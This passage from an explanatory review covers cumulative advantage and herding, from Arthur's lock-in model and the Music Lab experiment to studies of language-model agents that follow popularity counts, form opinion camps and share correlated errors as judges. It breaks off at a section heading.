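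Suppose that a buyer who prefers B would get a value of *b* from B and a smaller value *a* from A if nobody had adopted either. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds *s* to its value. This buyer will choose A anyway once

*n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s*,

where *n_A* and *n_B* are the numbers of earlier adopters. If the natural preference is worth 10 and each adopter adds 2, a lead of six is enough. From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, and its lead can only grow. Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead goes up or down by one at random with each buyer. If the buyers who prefer A would switch to B at the same lead, the market locks in after 36 buyers on average.

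Arthur's "small events" are whatever an observer leaves out of the model, in this case the order in which buyers arrive. For example, on an island where cars have just appeared, a dog running into the road might help decide which side everyone ends up driving on. Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology, that knowing supply and demand isn't enough to predict the winner, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the 1983 paper, gives the QWERTY keyboard and VHS videotape as examples of inferior technologies that won.

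The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that an outcome can persist without being inefficient. In their view, a persistent outcome is inefficient only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would be worthwhile. They doubt that the keyboard or the videotape meets these conditions. The objection is hard to settle from history alone, because nobody can rerun the 1980s to see which videotape format people would have chosen without knowing what others had bought.

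Researchers can do this with songs. A song also doesn't sound better because strangers have downloaded it, so Arthur's reason for following the crowd doesn't apply. Popularity can matter only by drawing attention to a song or changing what people think of it.

### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created a music website for an experiment now known as Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to as many as they liked and download a song free after rating it.

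The software randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent world, where they saw only the names of the songs and bands. It divided the rest among eight influence worlds, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with no downloads and ran separately.

The first of the two experiments showed the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. The second showed visitors to the influence worlds a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. Later researchers call the first setup weak influence and the second strong influence.

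Downloads were more unequal in every influence world than in the independent one, and the increase was larger with the ordered list. The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. The influence worlds differed more from one another than random halves of the independent world did, and the ordered list again had the larger effect. The comparison between the two lists is less reliable because the two experiments drew on different visitors. About 36 per cent were female in the first and 74 per cent in the second, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

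A song's share in the independent world, where people could not see what others chose, measures its intrinsic appeal. In the influence worlds, the songs with the most appeal rarely did badly and those with the least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability, rather than poor judgment of music, is why experts fail to predict hits. Yet to someone who saw only one world, its hits would seem easy to explain afterwards.

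### The same market with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab to 13 language models. The researchers used the music generator Suno to make 48 new songs, which reduced the risk that a model would know them from its training data. The agents read titles and lyrics but heard no music. Each had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music.

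Each agent saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and answered yes or no to whether it would recommend each song to others. It acted once and exchanged no messages. For each model, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. Eight of the influence worlds listed the songs in random order and showed the number of earlier recommendations beside each title. The other eight showed the same information but listed the most recommended songs first.

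The counts appeared again beside the lyrics, so a song's popularity could make agents more likely to read it and then more likely to recommend it.

All 13 populations moved away from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*Σ p_i × log(p_i/q_i)*,

where *p_i* is song *i*'s share of recommendations in an influence world and *q_i* its share in the independent world. The result is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Under strong influence, it averaged about 0.50 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 1.62 for the other eight. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical recommendation by a non-reasoning agent went to a song with five times its independent share. For the reasoning models, the share was about two thirds above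 its independent level.

The worlds also differed greatly from one another. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, more than the average share of 2.1 per cent. About 57 per cent of one world's recommendations would have to go to different songs for it to match another. This figure was roughly 37 per cent for reasoning models and 70 per cent for the others, compared with about 7 per cent for two groups of 720 agents choosing independently.

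To see how much the first choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues correlated songs' shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among all later agents in the same world. The table compares these correlations with those between intrinsic appeal and final popularity. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no prediction.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
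|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Average of reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average of other models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor of later choices for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence, all but GPT-5, and for all 13 under strong influence. The gap between the two correlations is better evidence that luck decided the outcome than a high correlation with the first 30 alone, because 30 agents with the same tastes as everyone else would also predict later choices. Under strong influence, the gap averaged 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for the rest. Later Gemma 3 4B agents almost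 exactly reproduced the early shares, which had little relation to the model's independent choices.

The figure of 0.316 for people under weak influence probably understates how much their early choices mattered. Thirty people made only about 36 downloads in the first experiment, fewer than one per song, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. A ranking based on so few downloads is mostly noise, so it would predict later popularity poorly even if early leads had a strong effect.

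### More capable models

Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other tasks, tended to stay closer to their independent choices. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence. It was −0.55 under weak influence, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Hashemi and colleagues also report a correlation of about −0.7 between score and relative unpredictability. They calculate relative unpredictability by dividing the difference between influence worlds by the difference between independent groups. This ratio can be misleading. When agents read 12 songs instead of four, the influence worlds became slightly more alike, but the ratio rose from 8.6 to 13.0 because the difference between independent groups shrank by a larger proportion.

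It is also hard to separate reasoning from general capability. The reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11. Every reasoning model except GPT-5 nano, which scored only 19, stayed closer to its independent choices than all the non-reasoning models did. The 13 models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning makes agents more independent. Running one model with and without reasoning would be a better test. Reasoning didn't make agents ignore the counts, since DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned popularity in every log.

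### Whether early mistakes correct themselves

An undeserved early lead may not last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that an inferior option can hold its share only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as that share. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose the option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first people happen to choose it. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and to popularity, 55 per cent of them choose it. The next people see this smaller majority and are less likely to choose the option.

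How long correction takes depends on the weight that people give to popularity. Let *q* be the share an option would get without influence and *s* its current share of all choices, and suppose that people choose it with probability

*(1 − w)q + ws*.

The expected gap between *s* and *q* then shrinks roughly in proportion to *n^−(1−w)*, where *n* is the number of choices so far. In van de Rijt's example, *w* is 0.5, so the gap halves each time the number of choices quadruples. If *w* is 0.9, the gap halves only after the number of choices grows about a thousandfold. If *w* is 1, people follow popularity alone, and the expected gap never shrinks, as in the Pólya urn.

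Lock-in on an inferior option requires a stronger or more abrupt response to popularity, such as a large jump in an option's appeal once it is barely ahead. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports experiments in which people's choices between two items could lock in when this jump outweighed the effect of the difference in quality. When the jump was smaller, the better item recovered.

Van de Rijt found signs of recovery in six earlier studies of people. In Solomon Asch's experiments, for example, 37 per cent of answers were wrong when everyone else in the room had given the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person answered correctly, the share of wrong answers fell to 9 per cent. Van de Rijt also ran a longer online experiment with seven choices between two alternatives. In every trial, the alternative that people preferred when choosing independently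 eventually dominated.

For Music Lab, he split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and correlated the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking in the independent world. A higher correlation in the later half means that later choices were closer to the songs' intrinsic appeal. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 influence worlds, from an average of 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the other world, it fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the favourite of all the other worlds in that experiment.

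The agents showed no such consistent recovery. When Hashemi and colleagues applied the same measure, some worlds moved towards intrinsic appeal and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. They call these "runaway cascades", but say that longer runs might still show correction. By the formula above, a gap would shrink by about 80 per cent between the 30th and the 720th choice if *w* were 0.5, but by only 27 per cent if it were 0.9. So agents that gave popularity a weight of 0.9 could seem locked in after 720 choices even though they were slowly returning to what they would choose independently.

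An unchanged correlation can also mean either that a population was stuck or that it never went far wrong. Among GPT-5 agents, songs' final popularity already matched their intrinsic appeal fairly well, so there was less to correct than among Gemma 3 4B agents. Van de Rijt used random samples from the independent world to estimate how high the correlation could be expected to be, and the human worlds came close to that level under weak influence. Computing the same benchmark for each language model would help distinguish the two cases.

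Van de Rijt suggests that people recovered because the counts helped them find good songs. With 48 unknown songs available, the first visitors missed many of the best ones, while later visitors could start with songs that others had liked. The counts only help in this way if listeners then judge each song for themselves. Agents that saw the count again while reading the lyrics may have let it influence that judgement too.

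### How far the comparison with people holds

Averaged over all 13 models, agents diverged from their independent choices about nine times as much as people did under weak influence and about four times as much under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence. But people and agents did slightly different tasks, and Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data only as a rough benchmark.

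People heard the music, which probably gave them a stronger reason to like or dislike a song than 150 words of lyrics would. If the lyrics gave agents little basis for choosing, it would be reasonable for them to follow the counts. But independent agents' recommendations were much more unequal than people's independent downloads, so the agents must have had shared preferences among the titles or lyrics.

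The agents also chose songs to recommend, while people chose songs to keep. A high count is more relevant to the agents' task, because someone recommending songs to strangers might sensibly consider what other people have liked, whereas a listener who dislikes a popular song has no reason to download it. Some of what looks like herding may therefore be an attempt to make good recommendations.

Every agent had to read exactly four songs, which is close to the average number that people heard. But half of the people listened to no more than one song and at least half downloaded nothing, so the human counts came disproportionately from a minority of keen listeners, while every agent had the same opportunity to affect the tally. Letting agents read 12 songs reduced their average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, so the limit of four explains some of the herding but not most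 of it.

Position on the page is a problem mainly for the human results. Even when songs were listed in random order, people strongly favoured those near the top, whereas most models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. When the most popular songs come first, some of people's apparent herding may be a habit of starting at the top. People would then be less susceptible to popularity than they seem, and the true difference between people and agents would be larger than the measured one. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that agents might also start to favour the top once they see counts. They suggest listing the least popular songs first, which would separate the effect of position from that of popularity.

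None of this undermines the comparison between agents that saw recommendation counts and agents that didn't, because both did the same task. The evidence that counts can lead identical populations of agents to favor different songs is much stronger than the evidence that agents herd more than people. To test whether agents herd more, researchers would have to give people the same lyrics and instructions as the agents.

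### How early choices can divide two parties

Cumulative advantage can also drive groups apart if each group follows its own members. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) showed this with American Democrats and Republicans. It used 20 statements on unfamiliar questions that might become controversial, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies.

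The first experiment had 2,271 participants in ten parallel worlds. In eight worlds, participants saw which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. The text was blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree, red if Republicans had, and purple if support was equal. In the other two worlds, participants did not see this information, and the parties did not differ significantly on any statement.

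With this information, the average difference between the parties more than doubled, but chance largely decided which party took which side. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, for instance, most Democrats endorsed a statement about student character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the reverse was true.

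The responses of the first ten participants to a statement correlated at 0.67 with the later difference between the parties. The parties' difference in the worlds without influence correlated with that later difference at only 0.18, though the paper gives this figure as 0.43 elsewhere. Either of these lower figures may understate the role of the parties' existing views, because differences too small to be significant are hard to measure accurately in a sample of 463 people.

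In a second experiment, existing views mattered more. Participants first explained why one party might favour a statement and then predicted which party would, with a chance to win $100. The researchers expected these tasks to strengthen social influence, but the tasks weakened it. The correlation with the first ten participants fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the worlds without influence was 0.69. Macy and colleagues conclude that the side each party takes becomes unpredictable when social influence is stronger than the statements' own appeal to each party.

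Neither of Macy and colleagues' experiments showed any sign of self-correction, and the researchers had designed them to make it unlikely. In Music Lab, every download of an unpopular song raised its count a little and made the next download more likely. In Macy and colleagues' experiments, participants saw only which party was ahead, so someone who broke with their party usually didn't change what the next person saw. Macy and colleagues argue that this design is more realistic, since people often know which party supports a policy without knowing by how much. If participants had seen exact percentages, the parties might have moved back towards their own views, as the listeners in Music Lab did.

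## Whether agents exchanging opinions split into camps

The participants in Macy and colleagues' study were already Democrats or Republicans. Language-model agents have no party unless a researcher assigns them one, and copies of the same model start with the same weights. If such agents still form camps, the cause may be how they respond to one another, or the personas, prompts or network the researcher supplied.

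### Three ways of changing an opinion

Suppose two agents rate a proposal from 0 to 100, one at 20 and the other at 80. Under the simplest rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot studied in 1974, each agent moves part of the way towards the others:

*new opinion = (1 − γ) × latest opinion + γ × neighbours' average*.

If γ is 0.3, the two agents move to 38 and 62, then to about 45 and 55, and eventually agree on 50. Agents that follow this rule reach agreement on any connected network.

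In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen described people who stay attached to their first view:

*new opinion = (1 − γ) × first opinion + γ × neighbours' average*.

With the same γ, the agents settle at about 34 and 66. This kind of anchoring can preserve a disagreement indefinitely but cannot make it larger than it was at the start.

Agents could also move away from those they disagree with, which social scientists call a backfire effect. If two agents start at 20 and 80 and each moves away by a tenth of the gap, they go to 14 and 86, then to about 7 and 93, and soon reach the ends of the scale. Of the three rules, only this one drives camps further apart, so distinguishing it from anchoring requires measuring the gap more than once.

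### How far an agent follows its neighbour

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured γ in language models instead of assuming a value. Yang showed an agent the same question repeatedly, changed only its neighbour's opinion, and fitted a line through the agent's answers. The slope of the line is γ. It was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so when a DeepSeek agent's neighbour was 10 points higher, the agent's answer rose by about 4 points. The slope was 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8.

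This response may not be especially social. When Yang replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number, γ hardly changed (from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek, and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude). The agents seem to have treated a neighbour's opinion as one more piece of evidence.

Yang then paired a strongly opinionated agent with a hostile neighbour. Agents of all five models either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or kept their own.

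In another test, Yang placed agents in two communities, one starting with low opinion scores and the other with high ones. With ordinary prompts, 38 to 55 per cent of the gap between the communities remained at the end. When the prompt told agents to favour information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), the gap grew only slightly, to 102 to 109 per cent of its original size.

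### Averaging or the model's own belief

Agents can also agree because their shared model already favors one answer. For example, a researcher might assign different views on the shape of the Earth to copies of a model that strongly favors the answer "round". The copies may all return to that answer, whatever the others say.

To detect this, Yang starts groups from different average opinions and compares where they begin with where they end. The underlying formula is

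*final average = (1 − κ) × initial average + κ × p*,

where *p* is the answer the model gives on its own and κ measures how strongly this prior belief pulls on the group. If κ is 0, each group keeps its initial average, and a plot of final against initial averages has a slope of 1. If κ is 1, every group ends at *p* and the slope is 0. For Claude and the claim that the Earth is flat, the slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1. The groups started at an average of 48 and Claude on its own answered about 2, which predicts a fall of 46 points. The measured fall was 46.2.

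On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, the average moved by no more than 1.5 points in any model's groups. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, the average fell by 28 points among Claude agents and 27 among GPT-5.5 agents. In DeepSeek groups, it fell by 18 points on the flat Earth claim and 6.5 on the vaccine claim. Yang counts that vaccine result as averaging, although its 95 per cent interval excludes zero. Gemini groups moved by less than half a point on every claim, so those that started out believing in a flat Earth would largely have kept that belief.

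The flat-Earth result has another possible explanation, because the model's belief is at the bottom of the scale and answers can't go any lower. Yang therefore also used facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Qwen groups ended near the model's own answer whether they started at 15 or 90, and Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly did the same. DeepSeek and Gemini groups kept their starting average.

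These results complicate the conclusion of a well-known 2023 simulation, in which Chuang and colleagues attributed consensus among language-model agents to an inherent bias towards accuracy. Yang argues that the simulation mixed two processes, because agents average their opinions on debatable claims but are pulled towards their prior beliefs on settled facts. The strength of that pull also depends on the model.

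A group whose members never change their minds keeps the same average opinion, so it would also pass the test, even though no averaging has taken place. Two equal-sized camps at 20 and 80 have the same average as a group that agrees on 50, so anyone using the test also has to check how far apart the agents' opinions end up.

### Written discussions that did not converge

The distance between agents affected the outcome when Yang had groups of six exchange written arguments for four rounds. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly agreed, with final spreads averaging 3.0 and 4.6 points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups finished with spreads of 59 to 76 points, although Yang had not given them confirmation bias.

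DeepSeek agents hardly moved in these discussions, although they had responded most to a single neighbour's number. Yang therefore measured how far an agent moves towards a whole group that argues in writing for a different view. This response was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the other three. Across 16 models, those that responded more strongly to the group tended to end with a smaller spread (correlation of −0.70).

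Simple averaging cannot explain why an agent would follow one neighbour but ignore five who agree with each other. In Yang's data, models that responded more to one neighbour tended to respond less to a group described in writing, though with 15 models this could be chance. A value of γ from a one-to-one test is therefore a poor guide to how a group will behave.

Yang's claim that "default societies do not spontaneously polarize" holds in the sense that agents did not move away from opponents. But agents running on three of the five models still disagreed widely after four rounds of discussion, and it is uncertain whether a longer discussion would have changed that. The Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, which did change their opinions, gave almost no weight to their first opinion and updated from their latest one, as in DeGroot's rule.

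### Committed personas and a control without discussion

A persona gives an agent a more lasting reason to hold its position, because it stays in the prompt throughout. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten agents one-sentence personas and had them discuss subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read the others' previous statements, wrote its own, and then answered six survey questions. The answers gave a score between −1 (against subsidies) and 1 (in favour).

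One set of personas covered a range of views, from a rural mechanic who is sceptical of electric vehicles to an enthusiastic early buyer. A second set had five convinced supporters and five convinced opponents. As a control, the researchers surveyed agents repeatedly without discussion, showing them only their own earlier answers. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores at the end of each run. For the mixed personas, it started at 0.47. Some of the control figures are derived from the differences that the researchers report.

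| Model | Mixed personas, discussion | Mixed personas, no discussion | Committed personas, discussion | Committed personas, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | – | – |

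In every mixed-persona group that held a discussion, the agents' opinions ended closer together than they began. But Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without hearing from each other, so discussion probably didn't cause their convergence. GPT-4.1 agents moved further apart on their own, and discussion reduced their differences.

Committed GPT-4.1 and Gemini agents stayed in two camps throughout, but only 60 per cent of the Opus 5 agents were still on their assigned side after the discussion, compared with all of them in the control. The researchers call this loss of an assigned stance "alignment drift" (not drift in the sense of random change) and attribute it to interaction. That explanation is convincing for the changes of side, but Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the control still moved about half as far, on average, as those in the discussion.

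GPT-4.1's committed supporters became more extreme during the discussion, moving from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. This need not be a backfire effect, because the gap between the GPT-4.1 camps grew even larger in the control, where there were no opponents to react against. Perhaps it grew there because an agent that repeatedly sees its own answers becomes more certain of them.

The same comparison weakens the paper's clearest evidence of growing division. The researchers gave agents with mixed personas group labels that matched their initial views, and made members of the same group influence each other more. Disagreement then rose from 0.47 to 0.58 among GPT-4.1 agents, but held steady or fell for every other model. However, agents with the same personas reached 0.60 on their own, so the labels may only have cancelled the moderating effect of discussion.

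When all the agents started neutral and their personas favoured neither side, no camps appeared in 30 rounds. The division in these experiments came from the personas, and the group labels added to it in some runs.

Of the classical rules the researchers tested, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule best described the opinions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, whereas Yang's Claude and GPT-5.5 agents mostly followed their latest opinion. The personas are a likely reason for the difference, since an agent that reads in every round that it is a sceptical mechanic stays anchored to that persona.

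### Agents that choose their contacts

The clearest case of camps forming without personas comes from a much larger network. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discuss partisan alignment, gun control or an abortion ban. The agents began with opinions on a five-point scale from left to right, and 40 per cent were neutral. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, chose whether to contact someone it knew or a random stranger, and tried to persuade that agent. It could also drop a contact. Agents then read the messages they had received and updated their opinions.

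The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5 per cent on partisan alignment, 5.1 per cent on abortion and 0.4 per cent on gun control. Most of the other agents ended up in either a left-leaning camp or a smaller right-leaning one. By the end, 48.5 to 88.3 per cent of interactions, depending on the issue, were between agents in the same camp. When the researchers used random contacts or a fixed network instead of letting agents choose their contacts, one camp dominated. The split therefore depended on agents choosing their contacts, although the prompts also asked them to persuade one another.

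Piao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's political bias had made the camps unequal. They paired agents that held the same opinion and found that right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after talking, while left-leaning agents never switched to the right. They then had agents check their messages and opinions against their current position and rewrite any that were inconsistent. This made the two camps roughly equal in size, and the researchers concluded that interaction, rather than the model's bias, had produced the division. But the check may have helped preserve the camps, because it required agents to stay consistent with what they already believed.

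The paper also reports a possible backfire effect, since agents sometimes moved towards a more extreme view after contact with opponents. This is weaker evidence than Yang's experiment, which changed only the neighbour's opinion. In the large network, an agent that heard from an opponent usually heard from allies too, and the allies could have caused the move. The difference in models may also matter, since GPT-3.5 is several years older than the models Yang tested.

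The paper measures polarisation as the average distance from neutral. Like Tanaka's U, this score can reach its maximum when all agents hold the same view, so the distribution of opinions is better evidence of two camps.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tried a milder form of choice, in which agents named the peers they took seriously and heard only from them. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose peers who agreed with them. Choice slowed convergence in these groups, where disagreement fell from 0.47 to 0.44, compared with a final level of 0.34 when everyone heard everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed no preference for peers who agreed with them and still converged.

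### Learning the opposite from a distrusted source

Camps can also form when agents learn whom to trust. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues simulated this in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using simple learning programs instead of language models. Each program answers yes or no to an issue by weighing 30 numerical features, and keeps an estimate of how reliable every other program is.

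When one program receives another's answer, its trust in that program rises if they agree and falls if they disagree. It also adjusts its own weights, towards the answer if it trusts the other program and away from the answer if it does not. A small disagreement can therefore create distrust, which pushes the program further from the other's answers and leads to more disagreement. Populations that started with random opinions and random levels of trust split into two camps, whose members agreed with and trusted one another and distrusted the other camp.

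The learning rule, rather than any persona, group label or fixed network, produced this division, because it moves agents' opinions away from those of speakers they distrust. To see whether language models learn similarly, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna questions about an invented archive, such as which of two canal locks opened earlier. They showed the model six records, an analyst's score on 20 earlier questions and the analyst's answer to the new one. They then counted how many further records it took to reverse the model's choice. The model's opinion moved in the direction the rule predicts in 94.7 per cent of 550 measurements.

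This does not contradict Yang's finding, because Yang's hostile neighbour had no record of being mostly wrong. If an analyst has been right on only 4 of 20 yes-or-no questions, it is sensible to believe the opposite of what the analyst says. An undecided listener who hears "yes" should put the chance of yes at about 20 per cent.

In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna raised its estimate of another agent's judgement after agreement and lowered it after disagreement, matching the rule in 86 per cent of cases. Each half of the feedback loop therefore has some support. But the researchers never tested language models on the whole loop, in which an agent comes to distrust a speaker merely for disagreeing and then learns the opposite of what it hears. This missing step is crucial because political opinions seldom come with a score out of 20.

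In some simulations, programs also carried arbitrary labels, A or B, and some or all of them overestimated how much they agreed with others of their own label. When every program had a moderate bias, the two camps largely followed the labels (label and opinion had a correlation of about 0.60). When only half of the programs had a bias, but a stronger one, trust followed the labels but opinions hardly did (a correlation of about 0.03). A population can therefore divide over whom to trust without its labelled groups holding different views.

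### Opinions as magnets

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents each. The agents answered two-choice maths problems or agreed or disagreed with political statements, then exchanged short messages for eight rounds. For the political statements, each agent had a persona based on a real survey respondent. The researchers marked each link in the network as friendly or unfriendly. Each agent read messages from its friendly contacts under a heading for sources it tends to agree with, and the rest under one for sources it tends to disagree with.

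To predict how opinions would change, they used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. In that model, each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random. Agreeing and disagreeing take the place of up and down. The probability that an agent agrees in the next round is

*1/(1 + exp(−h))*, with *h = g + a × F + b × E*.

Here *g* is the agent's own leaning, *F* is the number of friendly contacts who agree minus the number who disagree, and *E* is the same difference for unfriendly contacts. The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from observed changes of opinion. If *b* is positive, agents move towards the opinions of even their unfriendly contacts, and if it is negative, they move away from them.

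The estimates of *a* ranged from 0.99 to 3.03. *b* was also positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, and practically zero in a seventh. Only GPT-4o mini agents discussing politics clearly moved away from unfriendly contacts, with *a* at 3.00 and *b* at −0.47. If such an agent had no leaning of its own and its only contact agreed with a statement, it would also agree 95 per cent of the time if the contact was a friend and 38 per cent of the time if the contact was unfriendly. This is a real backfire effect, but the wording of the prompt encouraged it.

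El and colleagues tested their model's predictions on questions they had not used to fit it. Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so the accuracy measure gives equal weight to changes and non-changes, and always predicting no change scores 50 per cent. The model scored 75 to 86 per cent when predicting one round ahead, and 61 to 77 per cent when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions alone. It scored about 80 per cent one round ahead for groups of 64 that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

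Knowing the network did not always improve longer forecasts much. For Llama 3.1 8B agents on maths problems, the full model, which used the network, scored 60.8 per cent over the eight rounds on new networks. A simpler model that used only the population's average opinion scored 60.5 per cent.

The paper classifies communities as indifferent, polarised (divided into camps) or in consensus. It distinguishes polarisation from indifference by conviction, the average of the agents' squared opinions, which serves much the same purpose as Tanaka's disagreement energy V.

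These categories cannot show how common camps are, because the researchers chose the cut-offs so that each category would contain about a third of the observations for each model and type of question. The third with the lowest conviction counts as indifferent. The rest are split at the median strength of the average opinion, with the weaker half counted as polarised and the stronger half as consensus. About a third of the observations would therefore count as polarised even if nearly every community leaned clearly to one side.

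Changes over time are more informative, since the same cut-offs apply in every round. Indifference became rarer and consensus more common as agents talked. This trend depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers kept those on which agents' repeated answers varied most, which helps explain why the communities' opinions were weak at the start.

### Chance, direction and growing division

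Chance affects these discussions. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same personas, network and question, and the runs often followed different patterns. For example, the initial majority could hold in one run and be overturned in another. These runs don't cleanly demonstrate drift, because agents with personas discussing political statements do not start neutral. In the simulations by Caticha and colleagues, random initial differences determined which programs joined which camp, but the learning rule then drove the camps apart.

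The evidence that groups shift in one direction is stronger. Yang's groups returned to the view that the Earth is round, and GPT-3.5 agents tended to move left. But in three of the four models in El and colleagues' main experiments, political discussion moved majorities to the right more often than to the left. The choice of questions may explain part of this difference. If a model already gives a firm left-wing answer to a statement, its repeated answers vary little, so the researchers would probably have left that statement out. Neither the leftward nor the rightward result supports a general claim that discussion moves language models in one political direction.

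Most of the lasting divisions existed before the agents exchanged opinions. Yang's DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups kept the disagreements they brought to written discussions, and the communities with confirmation bias stayed almost exactly as far apart as they began. Committed GPT-4.1 agents moved apart, but they did so even when they had no opponents.

The clearest example of division growing through interaction is the 1,000-agent network of Piao and colleagues, where a mostly neutral or moderate population separated into camps once agents could choose their contacts. It is still unclear whether those agents were moving away from opponents or following allies. Researchers could find out by stopping such a simulation partway, changing one opponent's message to an agent while keeping its allies' messages the same, and measuring which way the agent moves.

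## Groups looking for a right answer

A group debating a factual question, such as the shape of the Earth, can settle on a wrong answer in much the same way as a group settles on a name for an object. The facts provide a reason to prefer the right answer, but this protects the group from an arbitrary start only if at least some of the agents know that reason and it persuades the others more than a mistake would.

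### How much agreement is worth

Suppose an agent working alone answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If five agents answer separately and all say yes, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the power of 5, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. If one agent says yes and the other four copy it, the probability is still 60 per cent.

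Agents can also make the same mistakes without hearing from each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better, and converted *n* judges into an effective number of independent ones:

*n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)*,

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full. If it is 1, as when everyone copies one judge, they all count as one. Ten judges built from five small models had a ρ of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the comparisons. Their ρ was 0.56 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.68), so the three counted as about 1.4. They were still good judges, and their majority was right 93 per cent of the time, but the second and third added little to the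 first.

Models' errors overlap more in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. The paper counts four of the six as genuine errors, each caused by a shared habit, such as giving an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

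### Debate without new evidence

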